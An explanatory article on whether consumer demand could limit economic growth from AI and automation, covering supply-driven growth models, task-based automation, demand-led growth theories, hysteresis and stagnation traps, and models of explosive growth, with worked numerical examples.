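# Demand constraints and the supply-driven assumption in growth models of AI and automation

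## Background: growth, automation and who buys the output

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), a demand constraint is a limit on growth that comes from how much people, firms and governments buy. Most research on AI and growth focuses instead on how much an economy can produce. If software and robots do the work that people now do, production no longer depends on a scarce supply of workers, and output could grow far faster. But wages pay for much of what households consume, and an economy in which machines do most of the work might pay far less in wages. This raises the question of who would buy the output, and whether demand would limit growth.

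Economists disagree about whether demand could limit growth from AI. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, points out that the leading models of growth from AI assume that consumer demand keeps pace with supply. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list "someone to buy the output" among the conditions that must all hold before AI can deliver such growth. The usual reply is that every sale still pays somebody. When income stops going to workers, it goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend it on consumption or on building more machines.

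The worry about who will buy the output also comes in three versions, which are easy to confuse, though evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Total spending may fall short of what the economy could produce, leaving workers and machines idle. The market for consumer goods may become too small to repay the cost of inventing and automating, even if no workers or machines are idle. Or people may come to want little more than they already have.

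### Production, income and spending

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year, after subtracting the goods that firms use up in making other goods. Statisticians can measure it as production, income or spending. For example, an island has a farm, a bakery and a workshop. The farm grows grain worth 30 and sells all of it to the bakery, which makes bread worth 80. The workshop builds ovens worth 20. Since the price of the bread already includes the grain, the bakery adds only 80 − 30 = 50. The island's GDP is 30 + 50 + 20 = 100.

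All of that value becomes somebody's income. If the three firms pay 60 in wages, the other 40 goes to their owners as profit, and the total is again 100.

On the spending side, households buy bread for 65 and imported fruit for 5, which makes consumption (C) 70. The bakery buys the ovens, so investment (I) is 20; economists use the word for new equipment, buildings and stocks of goods, and do not count the purchase of shares. The government buys bread for schools at a cost of 10 (G). Foreigners buy the last 5 of bread, which exactly offsets the imported fruit, so net exports (NX) are zero. Hence:

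Y = C + I + G + NX = 70 + 20 + 10 + 0 = 100

Economists who study AI use the same accounts but choose their own categories. Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, divide income among workers, the providers of AI and the financial investors who pay for new products. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, leave out trade and government purchases, and divide spending into workers' consumption, capital owners' consumption and investment.

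The three totals always agree because of how statisticians define them. If the bakery makes bread worth 80 and sells only 75 of it, the unsold 5 counts as investment in stocks and the books still balance, but the bakery later cuts production and lays people off. So the accounts cannot show whether buyers wanted everything the economy could have made. That depends on aggregate demand, which is total spending on the economy's output, and potential output, which is what the economy would produce with its workers and capital fully employed. If the island could produce 110 and its customers want only 100, GDP is 100 on all three counts and the other 10 is not produced. Much of the dispute is about whether such a gap can last for decades. Say's law, the doctrine that producing goods creates enough income and spending to buy them, rules it out.

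How much households spend depends on who receives the income. The marginal propensity to consume is the fraction of an extra unit of income that a household spends. Suppose it is 0.9 for the island's workers and 0.4 for its owners, and each group spends that same fraction of its total income. Workers then consume 54 of their 60 and owners 16 of their 40, which gives the 70 above. The remaining 30 goes to taxes and saving, which pay for the school bread and the ovens.

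If 10 moves from wages to profits, workers cut their consumption by 9, owners raise theirs by 4, and C falls by 5 to 65. Total spending also falls unless investment, government purchases and net exports together rise by 5. These numbers are invented, but much of the argument over AI and demand is about how large each change would be in a real economy and how long any shortfall would last.

### What a growth model contains

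A growth model is a set of equations for how output develops over years or decades. At its centre is a production function, which gives the output that any combination of inputs can yield. A common choice is the Cobb–Douglas form:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how strongly output responds to capital. If α is one third, 10 per cent more capital yields only about 3 per cent more output. Because of these diminishing returns, adding machines to a fixed workforce cannot by itself keep output per person rising for ever. A must also keep rising, and growth models differ mainly in what makes it rise.

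Exogenous growth models take the pace of technical progress as given, so they don't explain growth per person, which dies away without that progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces endogenous growth theory, which arose in the 1980s, to dissatisfaction with this. In endogenous growth models, progress results from decisions within the economy, such as a firm paying for research because it expects to profit from a new product. Gries and Naudé start from a well-known version by Paul Romer, in which each entrepreneur brings a new intermediate good to market and earns a monopoly profit on it.

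Semi-endogenous growth lies between the two. People inside the economy produce the progress, but its long-run rate depends partly on a driver fixed outside the model, usually population growth. The economist Matt Clancy illustrates this in *The Great Inflection*, a published debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Suppose inventing gets harder, so that every research task takes 1 per cent more hours each year to sustain the same pace of progress. Progress would gradually slow if the number of researchers stayed constant. It would stay steady if the number of researchers grew by 1 per cent a year, or if machines took over 1 per cent of the tasks each year and the people who had been doing them moved to the remaining tasks.

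Gries and Naudé use "semi-endogenous" differently. In their model, new inventions come from outside the economy, but the number that reach the market depends on conditions inside it, including how much buyers demand.

### Automation as a change in who does which task

Most recent work on AI and growth describes automation with a task model, an approach that owes much to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In this model, production consists of many tasks that either labour or machines can perform, within the limits of current technology. Automation means that machines take over tasks that people used to do.

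Fornaro and Wolf use a version simple enough to follow from start to finish. They arrange all tasks on a line from 0 to 1. Up to a point J, either machines or people can do the work; beyond J, only people can. For each task below J, a firm compares the cost of a machine with the cost of a worker, allowing for how much each gets done, and picks the cheaper. An advance in AI is a rise in J. If machines are always the cheaper option where they are available, total output is:

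Y = (γₖK / J)^J · (γₗL / (1 − J))^(1−J)

The two γ terms are the productivity of a machine and of a worker. This is again a Cobb–Douglas function, but its exponents now change with J.

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. In this model every task accounts for an equal part of total spending, so the labour share equals the share of tasks left to people, 1 − J. If J rises from 0.4, its value on the island, to 0.5, the labour share falls from 60 to 50 per cent. Total wages need not fall with it. If the same advance raised the island's GDP from 100 to 130, the wage bill would rise from 60 to 65.

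J also need not be the full explanation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the forces that Acemoglu and Restrepo identified. Automation displaces workers from their old tasks, but it also raises productivity, which can increase the demand for labour elsewhere, and new tasks may appear in which people have the advantage. The effect on employment depends on the balance among these forces.

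Another way to describe automation is by the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 2, firms use 2 per cent more AI per worker. Since each unit is 1 per cent cheaper, their spending on AI grows by about 1 per cent relative to the wage bill, and labour's share falls. If σ is 0.5, they use only half a per cent more AI per worker, and labour's share rises. The dividing line is 1, as in the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), where more AI lowers the labour share if and only if σ is above 1. In that model, wages can rise even as the labour share falls.

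Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret the evidence as showing that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is no more than 1 today. They reserve the term "transformative AI" for systems that would make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Labour's share can fall even without a higher elasticity. In Fornaro and Wolf's task model, the production function has an elasticity of exactly 1 for any given J, but labour's share still falls when J rises, because machines take over whole tasks that they could not do before.

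The elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is easy to mistake for σ, measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it well below 1 in their model of automation, so the tasks that improve slowly, the "weak links", hold back the rest. In the same model, machines can therefore replace people easily within a task even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

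### How fast is explosive?

Growth in rich countries has long been steady. According to Trammell and Korinek, technology has raised labour productivity in the developed world by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Total GDP grows somewhat faster where the population is also growing. Gries and Naudé cite Robert Gordon's figures for the United States, which show average growth of 3.7 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, 3.1 per cent from 1970 to 2006, and only 1.35 per cent in the following decade. For rich countries in recent decades, 2 to 3 per cent a year is a fair summary of growth.

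Explosive growth usually means growth in output of about 30 per cent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent global rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) likewise discuss a roughly tenfold acceleration, comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Clancy and Besiroglu also use a tenfold increase, but require the faster growth to last at least a decade. Clancy starts from GDP per person, which grew about 2 per cent a year in the twentieth century, so their threshold is nearer 20 per cent.

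Compounding makes the distance between these rates larger than it looks:

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7 years | 4.2 |
| 20% | 4 years | 15 |
| 30% | under 3 years | 51 |

In some models, explosive growth means that the growth rate itself rises without limit. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with robots that build more robots while their designs keep improving, so that the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. An economy growing at a constant 30 per cent would meet the usual threshold for explosive growth but not this stronger definition.

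Forecasts from people close to the AI industry fall on both sides of 30 per cent annual growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 per cent and beyond. They also quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on the economy doubling, which would be 100 per cent growth if it happened within a year. An argument that demand rules out growth of 100 per cent might not rule out 10 to 15 per cent.

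### Who raised the demand question

Economists have long feared that an economy might save more than it invests for years, a problem usually called secular stagnation, a term they trace to Alvin Hansen in 1939. Gries and Naudé applied a related concern to AI in November 2018, when they could find almost no growth models with AI that allowed for demand constraints. Their *Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth* (2020) combined the task approach with a model that drops the representative household, a single household that stands for all consumers. In their book *Artificial Intelligence, Growth, and Inequality*, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) ask whether growth models should treat economies as supply driven at all. Other economists took up the subject in 2026. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examined in March how one firm's layoffs affect its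 rivals' sales, and Fornaro and Wolf's study of monetary and fiscal policy followed in April. In June, the Bank of Canada published *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), and the BIS addressed the subject in its annual report. On 12 October, the BIS published Rungcharoenkitkul's *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (2026), a working paper on the reward for innovation in a shrinking consumer market.

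## What it means to assume that an economy is supply driven

A growth model is supply driven if long-run output depends only on inputs and technology, because the model assumes that total spending always matches what the economy can produce. If an economy could produce 110 units of output but its customers wanted only 100, such a model would still put its GDP at 110. An economist can use the model without believing that customers always want the full amount, as long as any gap closes quickly compared with the decades the model covers.

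A supply-driven model sets output at Y = F(K, L, A), where F is the production function, K is all the capital in the economy, L is everybody who wants to work and A is technology. Spending does not appear in the equation. Leaving it out is justified if Say's law holds, meaning that production generates enough spending to buy everything produced. The law can fail because people may not spend all the income they earn from production. If someone leaves 10 in the bank, spending falls short by 10 unless somebody else borrows the money and spends it. A supply-driven model therefore needs a way to turn all saving into investment.

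Robert Solow's growth model of 1956, from which most later ones descend, does this in the simplest way. Households save a fixed fraction s of their income, and the economy invests exactly that amount:

change in K = sY − δK

Here δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Firms do not separately decide whether they expect enough customers to justify a new machine. If households save more, the economy builds more machines and output rises. In an economy where firms invest only when they expect higher sales, more saving could lower output, because households would buy less and firms would have no reason to build new machines.

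Solow's shortcut is reasonable if markets clear. Wages then adjust until firms want to hire everybody who wants a job, and the interest rate adjusts until firms want to borrow everything households want to save.

### One household for everybody

Later models let households choose how much to save. Usually a single representative household plans consumption for the whole economy, and its best plan satisfies the Euler equation:

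Ċ / C = (r − ρ) / η

The left side is the growth rate of consumption, C. On the right, r is the real interest rate, which rewards waiting, ρ measures the household's impatience, and η measures how much the household dislikes consumption that varies from year to year. If r is 5 per cent, ρ is 1 per cent and η is 2, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. If η is 4, it grows by only 1 per cent, because the household is less willing to give up consumption now for more later. Economists call 1/η the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. A footnote in Gries and Naudé gives that name to η itself, but their equation is correct only if η is the inverse of that elasticity.

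The split of income between wages and profits does not affect spending in a model with a representative household, because that household receives all the wages and all the profits. If 10 units of income move from wages to profits, the household's total income stays the same, and so does its spending.

A model can legitimately treat millions of households as one if they share the same ρ and η and can borrow and lend freely at the same interest rate. Each household then consumes the same fraction of its lifetime resources, meaning its wealth plus the present value of its future earnings. Moving resources from a poor household to a rich one therefore leaves total consumption unchanged. This result fails if rich households are more patient or if poor ones cannot borrow.

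For this reason, Gries and Naudé drop the representative household, though they still assume that each group of households plans rationally over time. In *The Race of Man and Machine* (2021), they make the same objection to Acemoglu and Restrepo's growth model of automation and replace its single household with two groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo had themselves warned that the gains from automation might go to a narrow group with a much lower marginal propensity to consume than the people who lose income.

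Dropping the representative household makes spending depend on distribution, but this alone does not create a shortfall in demand. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers and capital owners spend very differently, yet the economy stays at full employment as long as the central bank can set the interest rate this requires. Output remains below potential only if something also stops wages, prices or interest rates from adjusting.

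### Demand inside endogenous growth models

Demand plays a role in endogenous growth models, because firms in these models innovate for profit, and profit depends on sales. Critics sometimes miss this and say that the models leave demand out altogether.

In the standard version of the model that Gries and Naudé build on, launching a new product costs ν and brings in a profit of π every year. At an interest rate of r, that stream of profit is worth π/r. Entrepreneurs keep launching products until the value of a new one equals its cost, which gives r = π/ν. Putting this into the Euler equation gives the growth rate of the economy, g:

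g = (π/ν − ρ) / η

Suppose launching a product costs 100 and earns a profit of 5 a year. The interest rate is then 5 per cent, and with ρ at 1 per cent and η at 2, growth is (5 − 1)/2 = 2 per cent. If every product sold a fifth less, profit would fall to 4, the interest rate to 4 per cent and growth to 1.5 per cent.

The standard model leaves out the possibility that sales fall because customers spend less. Profit per product is proportional to the labour and other services that firms use in production, and the model assumes full employment, so firms use everything available. Sales can be a fifth lower in a country with a fifth fewer workers, but the model excludes the case where sales are lower because customers have cut their spending and left a fifth of the workers idle.

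### Three meanings of "demand constraint"

The most familiar meaning of a demand constraint is a shortfall in spending. For example, a car plant that could make 1,000 cars a week has orders for only 900 and lays off a shift. Fornaro and Wolf use "demand" in this sense. In their model, involuntary unemployment appears when automation shifts income towards capital owners and the central bank does not respond.

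The market for an innovation can also be too small, which is a demand bottleneck. Suppose a company could automate the drafting of wills for a development cost of 100 million, and would earn 10 from each customer. The project would be profitable only with more than 10 million customers. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report, is about this kind of constraint. In its demand-bottleneck scenario, growth first rises above the historical 2 per cent a year and later falls below it, because the consumer market shrinks and further automation is no longer profitable.

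People already have as much as they want of some goods. A family that can afford ten times as much salt, for example, does not eat ten times as much. Satiation would limit the growth of a whole economy only if it happened with nearly all goods and services at once. The best-known version of this idea is in John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, where he imagined people a century later meeting their basic needs by working about fifteen hours a week. Keynes made an exception for the desire to be better off than others, which may have no limit.

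None of the main models of AI and demand relies on satiated wants. The capital owners in Fornaro and Wolf's model come closest, since they save a larger share of their income as they grow richer, but even they always prefer more consumption to less. Gries and Naudé combine the other two meanings. In their model, weak demand forces firms to move labour from production to finding customers, which holds output below potential. Weak demand also reduces the number of new products that reach the market.

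The same policy would have different effects under the three constraints. Suppose a government taxed wealthy savers and gave the money to households that usually spend what they get. If there were a spending shortfall, idle plants could reopen within months. In a demand bottleneck with full employment, total output could not rise at once, but projects like the automated wills might become profitable. If wants were satiated, the households would save the money too.

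### Why most growth economists make the assumption

The usual defence of the supply-driven assumption is that spending shortfalls correct themselves, or policy corrects them, within a few years. Firms with unsold goods cut their prices, and workers without jobs eventually accept lower wages. The central bank lowers interest rates, which makes it cheaper to build a factory or buy a house and less rewarding to save. Governments can cut taxes or spend more. Once the shortfall is gone, output again depends on workers, capital and technology. *Does Monetary Policy Have Long-Run Effects?* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2023) describes the corresponding view of monetary policy, that it smooths the business cycle and has only temporary effects.

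The supply-driven assumption is also defensible because even a permanent shortfall in spending need not change the growth rate. If spending is always 10 per cent below potential output, actual output still grows as fast as potential output. The economy reaches any given level of output about five years late if growth is 2 per cent a year, and about five months late if it is 30 per cent. A spending shortfall can therefore prevent explosive growth only if it keeps widening or slows the growth of potential output.

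*Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2023) reviews decades of research on whether economies return to their earlier path after a recession. Some of that research supports the defence. In 1982, Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested fourteen long series of American economic data for a tendency to return to a stable path. They found it only in unemployment, as one would expect if the labour market eventually recovers from slumps. Chang-Jin Kim, James Morley and Jeremy Piger found in 2005 that American output rebounds strongly after recessions, so little of the loss is permanent.

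In 1989, Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah separated demand shocks from technology shocks by defining demand shocks as the ones whose effect on output fades. As Cerra and colleagues explain, this method uses persistence to tell the two apart. Their influential result deserves less weight because the method cannot also show that demand has no lasting effect.

### Growth theories in which demand matters

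The opposing tradition goes back to the 1930s, when Keynes and the Polish economist Michał Kalecki argued that total spending determines output and that nothing guarantees full employment. Kalecki's reasoning applies directly to automation. In an economy without government or foreign trade, where workers spend all their wages, profits must equal investment plus the owners' consumption. Suppose investment is 20 and owners consume half their profits. Profits are then 40, made up of 20 in investment and 20 in consumption. If wages are 60 per cent of income, profits are the other 40 per cent, so total income is 100.

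If automation lowers the labour share to 50 per cent and investment stays at 20, profits stay at 40. Because profits are now half of total income, total income falls from 100 to 80 and wages fall from 60 to 40. The owners receive a larger share of income but no more profit. This result depends heavily on the assumption that investment is fixed. If investment rose from 20 to 25, profits would be 50 and total income would stay at 100.

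Roy Harrod extended the argument from output to growth in 1939. Take an economy that produces 100, saves 20 and needs 4 units of capital for each extra unit of output. If all the saving goes into machines, capacity rises by 20/4 = 5, so demand must grow by 5 per cent for the new machines to be fully used. If demand grows by only 3 per cent, some machines stand idle, firms cut back on investment and spending weakens further. Solow answered that capital per unit of output is not fixed. When saving is plentiful, capital becomes cheap and firms use more of it. With 6.7 units of capital per extra unit of output, 3 per cent growth absorbs all the saving. Keynesians reply that firms will not install more machines, however cheap, if they cannot sell the extra output.

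In the 1960s, Nicholas Kaldor argued that demand also affects productivity. He observed that countries whose manufacturing output grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and concluded that larger sales allow firms to specialise and learn. Causation could also run the other way, with more productive firms cutting their prices and selling more.

Amitava Dutt, in *Aggregate Demand, Aggregate Supply and Economic Growth* (2006), criticised mainstream growth theory for leaving out aggregate demand and Keynesian growth models for neglecting aggregate supply. Dutt had already argued in *Growth, Distribution and Technological Change* (1986) that a shortage of any one of demand, labour or capital could limit an economy in the long run. The 2006 model connects demand and supply by letting the pace of technical change respond to labour market conditions.

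Suppose the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year and output per worker by 2 per cent. Output must then grow by 3 per cent a year to keep unemployment constant. If spending grows by 4 per cent instead, unemployment falls, workers become scarce and firms look harder for ways to save labour. Once this raises growth in output per worker to 3 per cent, unemployment stops falling and the economy can continue to grow by 4 per cent. Weak demand has the opposite effect on growth in output per worker.

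Fazzari, Ferri and Variato (2017) reach a similar conclusion by modelling spending that does not depend on current income. In their model, labour supply and productivity adapt to demand, so an economy can settle at any of a range of growth and unemployment rates.

All these results require supply to follow demand, and advanced AI might weaken that link. If AI kept raising productivity regardless of how many people were out of work, weak demand would raise unemployment but would not slow technical progress.

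### Do recessions leave lasting damage?

If shortfalls in spending can lower potential output, recessions should reduce output even after they end. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an economy's present state depends on its past shocks. Interest in the idea revived after the 2008 global financial crisis because, as Cerra and colleagues report, output in the advanced economies remained far below its earlier trend for over a decade. James Hamilton's 1989 method for dating American recessions implied that a typical recession permanently lowers output by about 3 per cent. Kim, Morley and Piger found a strong rebound after recessions in the United States, but the rebound was very small in other countries.

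The statistical tests cannot show whether such losses are permanent, because a few decades of data are too short to distinguish a very slow return to trend from no return at all. This uncertainty matters little for AI forecasts, most of which cover a few decades at most. In a fifteen-year forecast, a gap that takes thirty years to close is nearly permanent. The cause of the losses matters more, because slower technical progress or a banking crisis could have reduced output without any independent weakness in demand.

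Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2024), in *The Long-Run Effects of Monetary Policy*, address the question of cause by studying interest rate changes that originated abroad. A country that ties its currency to another's and lets money cross its borders freely has to follow the other country's interest rates, whether or not they suit its own economy. Using annual data from 17 advanced economies between 1890 and 2015, excluding the world wars, they found that rate increases lowered output for more than a decade. Employment recovered, but the capital stock and productivity remained lower. Rate reductions had no such lasting effects.

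Other researchers disagree with both findings. Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* that some demand shocks in the United States permanently reduce employment and investment but hardly affect output per worker. The damage came from long-term unemployment and people leaving the labour force, mostly the least productive workers. Di Francesco and Carnevale (2025) used American data from 1983 to 2019 in *Are Hysteresis Effects Nonlinear?* and found that increases in demand eventually have effects as persistent as those of decreases.

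The effect of weak demand in an economy automated by AI depends on which channel is stronger. If weak demand mainly drives people out of the labour force, the loss of output should shrink as machines take over more of the work. If it reduces investment and productivity, it could slow growth even in a highly automated economy. The studies make it harder to treat short-run demand as separate from long-run supply. But they measure the effects of ordinary demand shocks and changes in interest rates, so they do not show how an economy would react to a labour share that falls for decades.

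### Secular stagnation and stagnation traps

Alvin Hansen's idea of secular stagnation, which dates from the Great Depression, goes further than hysteresis because the slump itself may not end on its own. In the modern version, the cause is a very low natural rate of interest, or r-star, the real interest rate at which spending equals potential output. Central banks cannot push their interest rates far below zero, since people can hold cash instead. If inflation is 2 per cent and the lowest possible interest rate is zero, the real rate cannot go below about −2 per cent. An economy that needs a real rate of −3 per cent for full employment will therefore stay below full employment.

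The long boom after the Second World War made Hansen's fears look mistaken. Lawrence Summers and Paul Krugman revived them in 2013 to explain Japan's slump since the early 1990s and the slow recoveries in the United States and the euro area after 2008. In these cases, interest rates near zero coincided with weak growth. But a slowdown in technical progress could also produce both, by giving firms fewer reasons to borrow.

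*Stagnation traps* (Benigno and Fornaro, 2018) combines the two explanations in a loop. Weak spending reduces profits, so firms invest less in innovation and productivity grows more slowly. Households then expect lower future incomes and spend less today. The central bank cuts its interest rate to zero and cannot cut it further. Pessimism alone can start the process, because people who expect slow growth spend less, which slows growth.

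In the 2015 draft of the paper, Benigno and Fornaro derive this result with a representative household and an Euler equation. Once the economy is growing steadily, the equation becomes:

G^(η−1) = β(1 + i) / p

Here G is the growth factor (1.02 for growth of 2 per cent), β measures patience, i is the central bank's interest rate and p is the inflation factor. The exponent is η − 1 because growth consists of better goods, which are an extra reward for waiting. Suppose η is 2, β is 0.99 and prices fall by 2 per cent a year (p = 0.98). Growth of 2 per cent then corresponds to an interest rate of about 1 per cent, and the economy can have full employment. But growth of 1 per cent also satisfies the equation, with an interest rate of zero and lasting unemployment.

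The trap can arise only if interest rates have a floor and innovation depends on profits. Without the floor, the central bank could always restore full employment. If technical progress continued regardless of profits, households would expect higher incomes and spend enough to keep the economy out of the trap. A large enough subsidy for innovation would also end it. In the basic model, the economy can grow inside the trap only if prices fall, but Benigno and Fornaro show that prices need not fall if households also save as a precaution.

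The model shows that demand can hold down growth indefinitely even when income distribution plays no part. It does not show how often this happens. Conditions in 2026 are also very different from those of the 2010s. In June, the BIS reported that inflation was rising again and that investors expected higher interest rates in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada.

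## How supply-driven models produce explosive growth

In a supply-driven model, growth becomes explosive when output can be invested in more of whatever limits production. Today the limit is mostly people, because a country can double its machines by investing but cannot double its workers or researchers that way. Korinek, in slides for the Bank of England, describes labour in the age of AI as reproducible, as capital already is. Korinek names two channels to faster growth: self-reproducing machines, which produce goods and more machines, and self-improving machines, which do research.

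### A growth rate that rises with output

A single equation is enough to show the feedback. Suppose output Y starts at 1 and grows according to

dY/dt = 0.03 · Y^1.5

where dY/dt is the increase in output per year. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, 0.03 · Y^0.5, which rises as the economy gets larger. It is 3 per cent at Y = 1 and 6 per cent at Y = 4. The solution is Y = 1/(1 − 0.015t)², where t is the number of years, so output becomes infinite after about 67 years.

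| Year | Output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 33 | 4 | 6% |
| 50 | 16 | 12% |
| 60 | 100 | 30% |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300% |

The moment when output becomes infinite is a mathematical singularity. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop applying before then. It implies that growth will keep speeding up for as long as the feedback continues unchanged, but not what will end the process or how rich the economy will be by then. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 1.5, it comes after 333 years. With an exponent of exactly 1, growth stays at 3 per cent for ever, and below 1 it slows down.

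The equation has no term for demand. Production rises a hundredfold between years 60 and 66, which would require buyers for all of that output.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a Type II growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate also rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. They interpret the writer Vernor Vinge's prediction of a "singularity" as Type II and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of one in 2045 as Type I.

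### Machines that replace workers

Adding machines to a fixed workforce brings diminishing returns. But if machines can do every task, doubling them doubles output, and the production function becomes

Y = A · K

where A is now the output that a unit of capital yields in a year. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, output grows at the rate

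g = sA − δ

Capital can then sustain growth without more workers or better technology, but the growth need not be fast. The simulations in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) start with investment at 20 per cent of GDP, depreciation at 5 per cent and capital worth 2.5 years of output, so A, the annual output per unit of capital, is 0.4. With these numbers, a fully automated economy would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3 per cent a year. To grow by 30 per cent at the same investment rate, it would need an A of 1.75, which means a machine would have to produce output worth its own cost in about seven months.

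Technical progress can make growth explosive. Trammell and Korinek point out that once labour is no longer scarce, it is worth directing research towards better machines, which raises A. If A starts at 0.4 and rises by 2 per cent a year, the result is a slow Type I explosion, in which output grows by 5 per cent a year at first, by 13 per cent after 35 years and by 29 per cent after 70.

Capital can drive growth alone if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, even if machines cannot match people at everything. The change does not require a sudden breakthrough either. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots can do all human work, but at a high price, and firms choose between buying robots and buying more equipment for their workers. If α is one third, robots become the better purchase once they cost less than twice as much as the equipment each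 worker already has. With equipment worth $200,000 per worker, a robot would have to cost less than $400,000. Since equipment per worker rises as an economy grows, even an expensive robot eventually becomes the better purchase.

Robots cannot reproduce natural resources. If production needs land in nearly fixed proportions, growth must eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, because natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. They prefer a milder assumption, in which land always earns 5 per cent of income and machines earn the rest. Growth then settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress. Technical progress of 1 per cent a year would give growth of 20 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent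 in an economy where capital earns a third of income and the number of workers is fixed.

### Machines that do research

The second route can begin while people still do most of the work in production. Everyone can use an idea at the same time, so a better chip design raises output wherever firms use the chip. Higher output pays for more computers, and if those computers can do research, they find more ideas.

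The loop weakens if ideas get harder to find. In the model that Trammell and Korinek use, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps, and β how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues puts λ/β at about one third, which means that research effort must grow by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent that technology advances. If machines do the research, their number grows in line with output. But a 1 per cent advance in technology raises output by only about 1 per cent, so research effort also rises by 1 per cent instead of the necessary 3. On this estimate, automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth unless the population also grew.

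The ratio varies widely between industries. The efficiency of computer chips has risen about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve them, which suggests a ratio of 5 rather than the average of one third. Trammell and Korinek also report a ratio above 1 for software. If research needed only better chips and software, automating it could make growth explode. However, Trammell and Korinek warn that these figures leave out what the industries gained from discoveries elsewhere. Automated researchers may also need information that only real economic activity generates, in which case research would again depend on the size of the economy. Weak sales could then slow progress even if machines did all the research.

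Automation could still speed up research for some time before ideas became too hard to find. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if the software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the chips' total computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

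The two routes strengthen each other. Suppose α is the share of production tasks that machines do and ξ is their share of research tasks. Better technology raises output directly, and part of the extra output becomes capital, which raises output again. If production and research both have the Cobb–Douglas form, growth explodes when

ξ / (1 − α) > β

For example, if β is 3 and machines do all the research (ξ = 1), they need to do more than two thirds of production. Aghion and colleagues reached a version of this result, a singularity without complete automation. Their original proof contained a mistake, but Trammell later supplied a correct one.

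In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research in which advances in one help the others. Better software might help engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips would then allow more software research. Besides this technological loop, they model an economic loop in which higher output finances more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, based on trends in AI progress, automating software research fully and other sectors by only 5 per cent leads to a singularity within six years.

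That result is striking given how little automation it involves outside software, but it depends on how far progress in one field carries over to others. Aghion and colleagues similarly caution that an AI may search for ideas much better than people do, but "it would not change what is in the pond". If the remaining discoveries are scarce enough, even full automation of research does not produce explosive growth.

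### Weak links

In the Cobb–Douglas models, a large enough quantity of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti argue that most production does not work this way. A hospital with unlimited diagnostic software still needs people to perform surgery and nurse patients. If tasks are complements in this sense, the slowest-improving ones limit total output.

Take an economy with two tasks and an elasticity of substitution between them of 0.5. With X₁ and X₂ as the amounts of the two tasks performed, output is

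Y = 1 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

If both amounts are 2, output is 1. Raising X₁ to 20 lifts output to 1.8, and raising it to infinity lifts output only to 2.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the United States. Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, while everything else stays the same. If σ is here the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

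(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so if σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the economy only about 2 per cent richer. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and σ is 0.3, the preferred value, infinite productivity in all of it would raise GDP by less than a fifth. This result depends heavily on σ. The gain would be 50 per cent if σ were 0.5, and GDP would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

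The software calculation is compatible with the six-year singularity of Davidson and colleagues because it covers only the effect of AI perfecting the tasks that software already does. It excludes the possibility that the software then invents better machines for all other tasks. Jones and Tonetti include this possibility in their full model, where automation produces ideas that lead to more automation.

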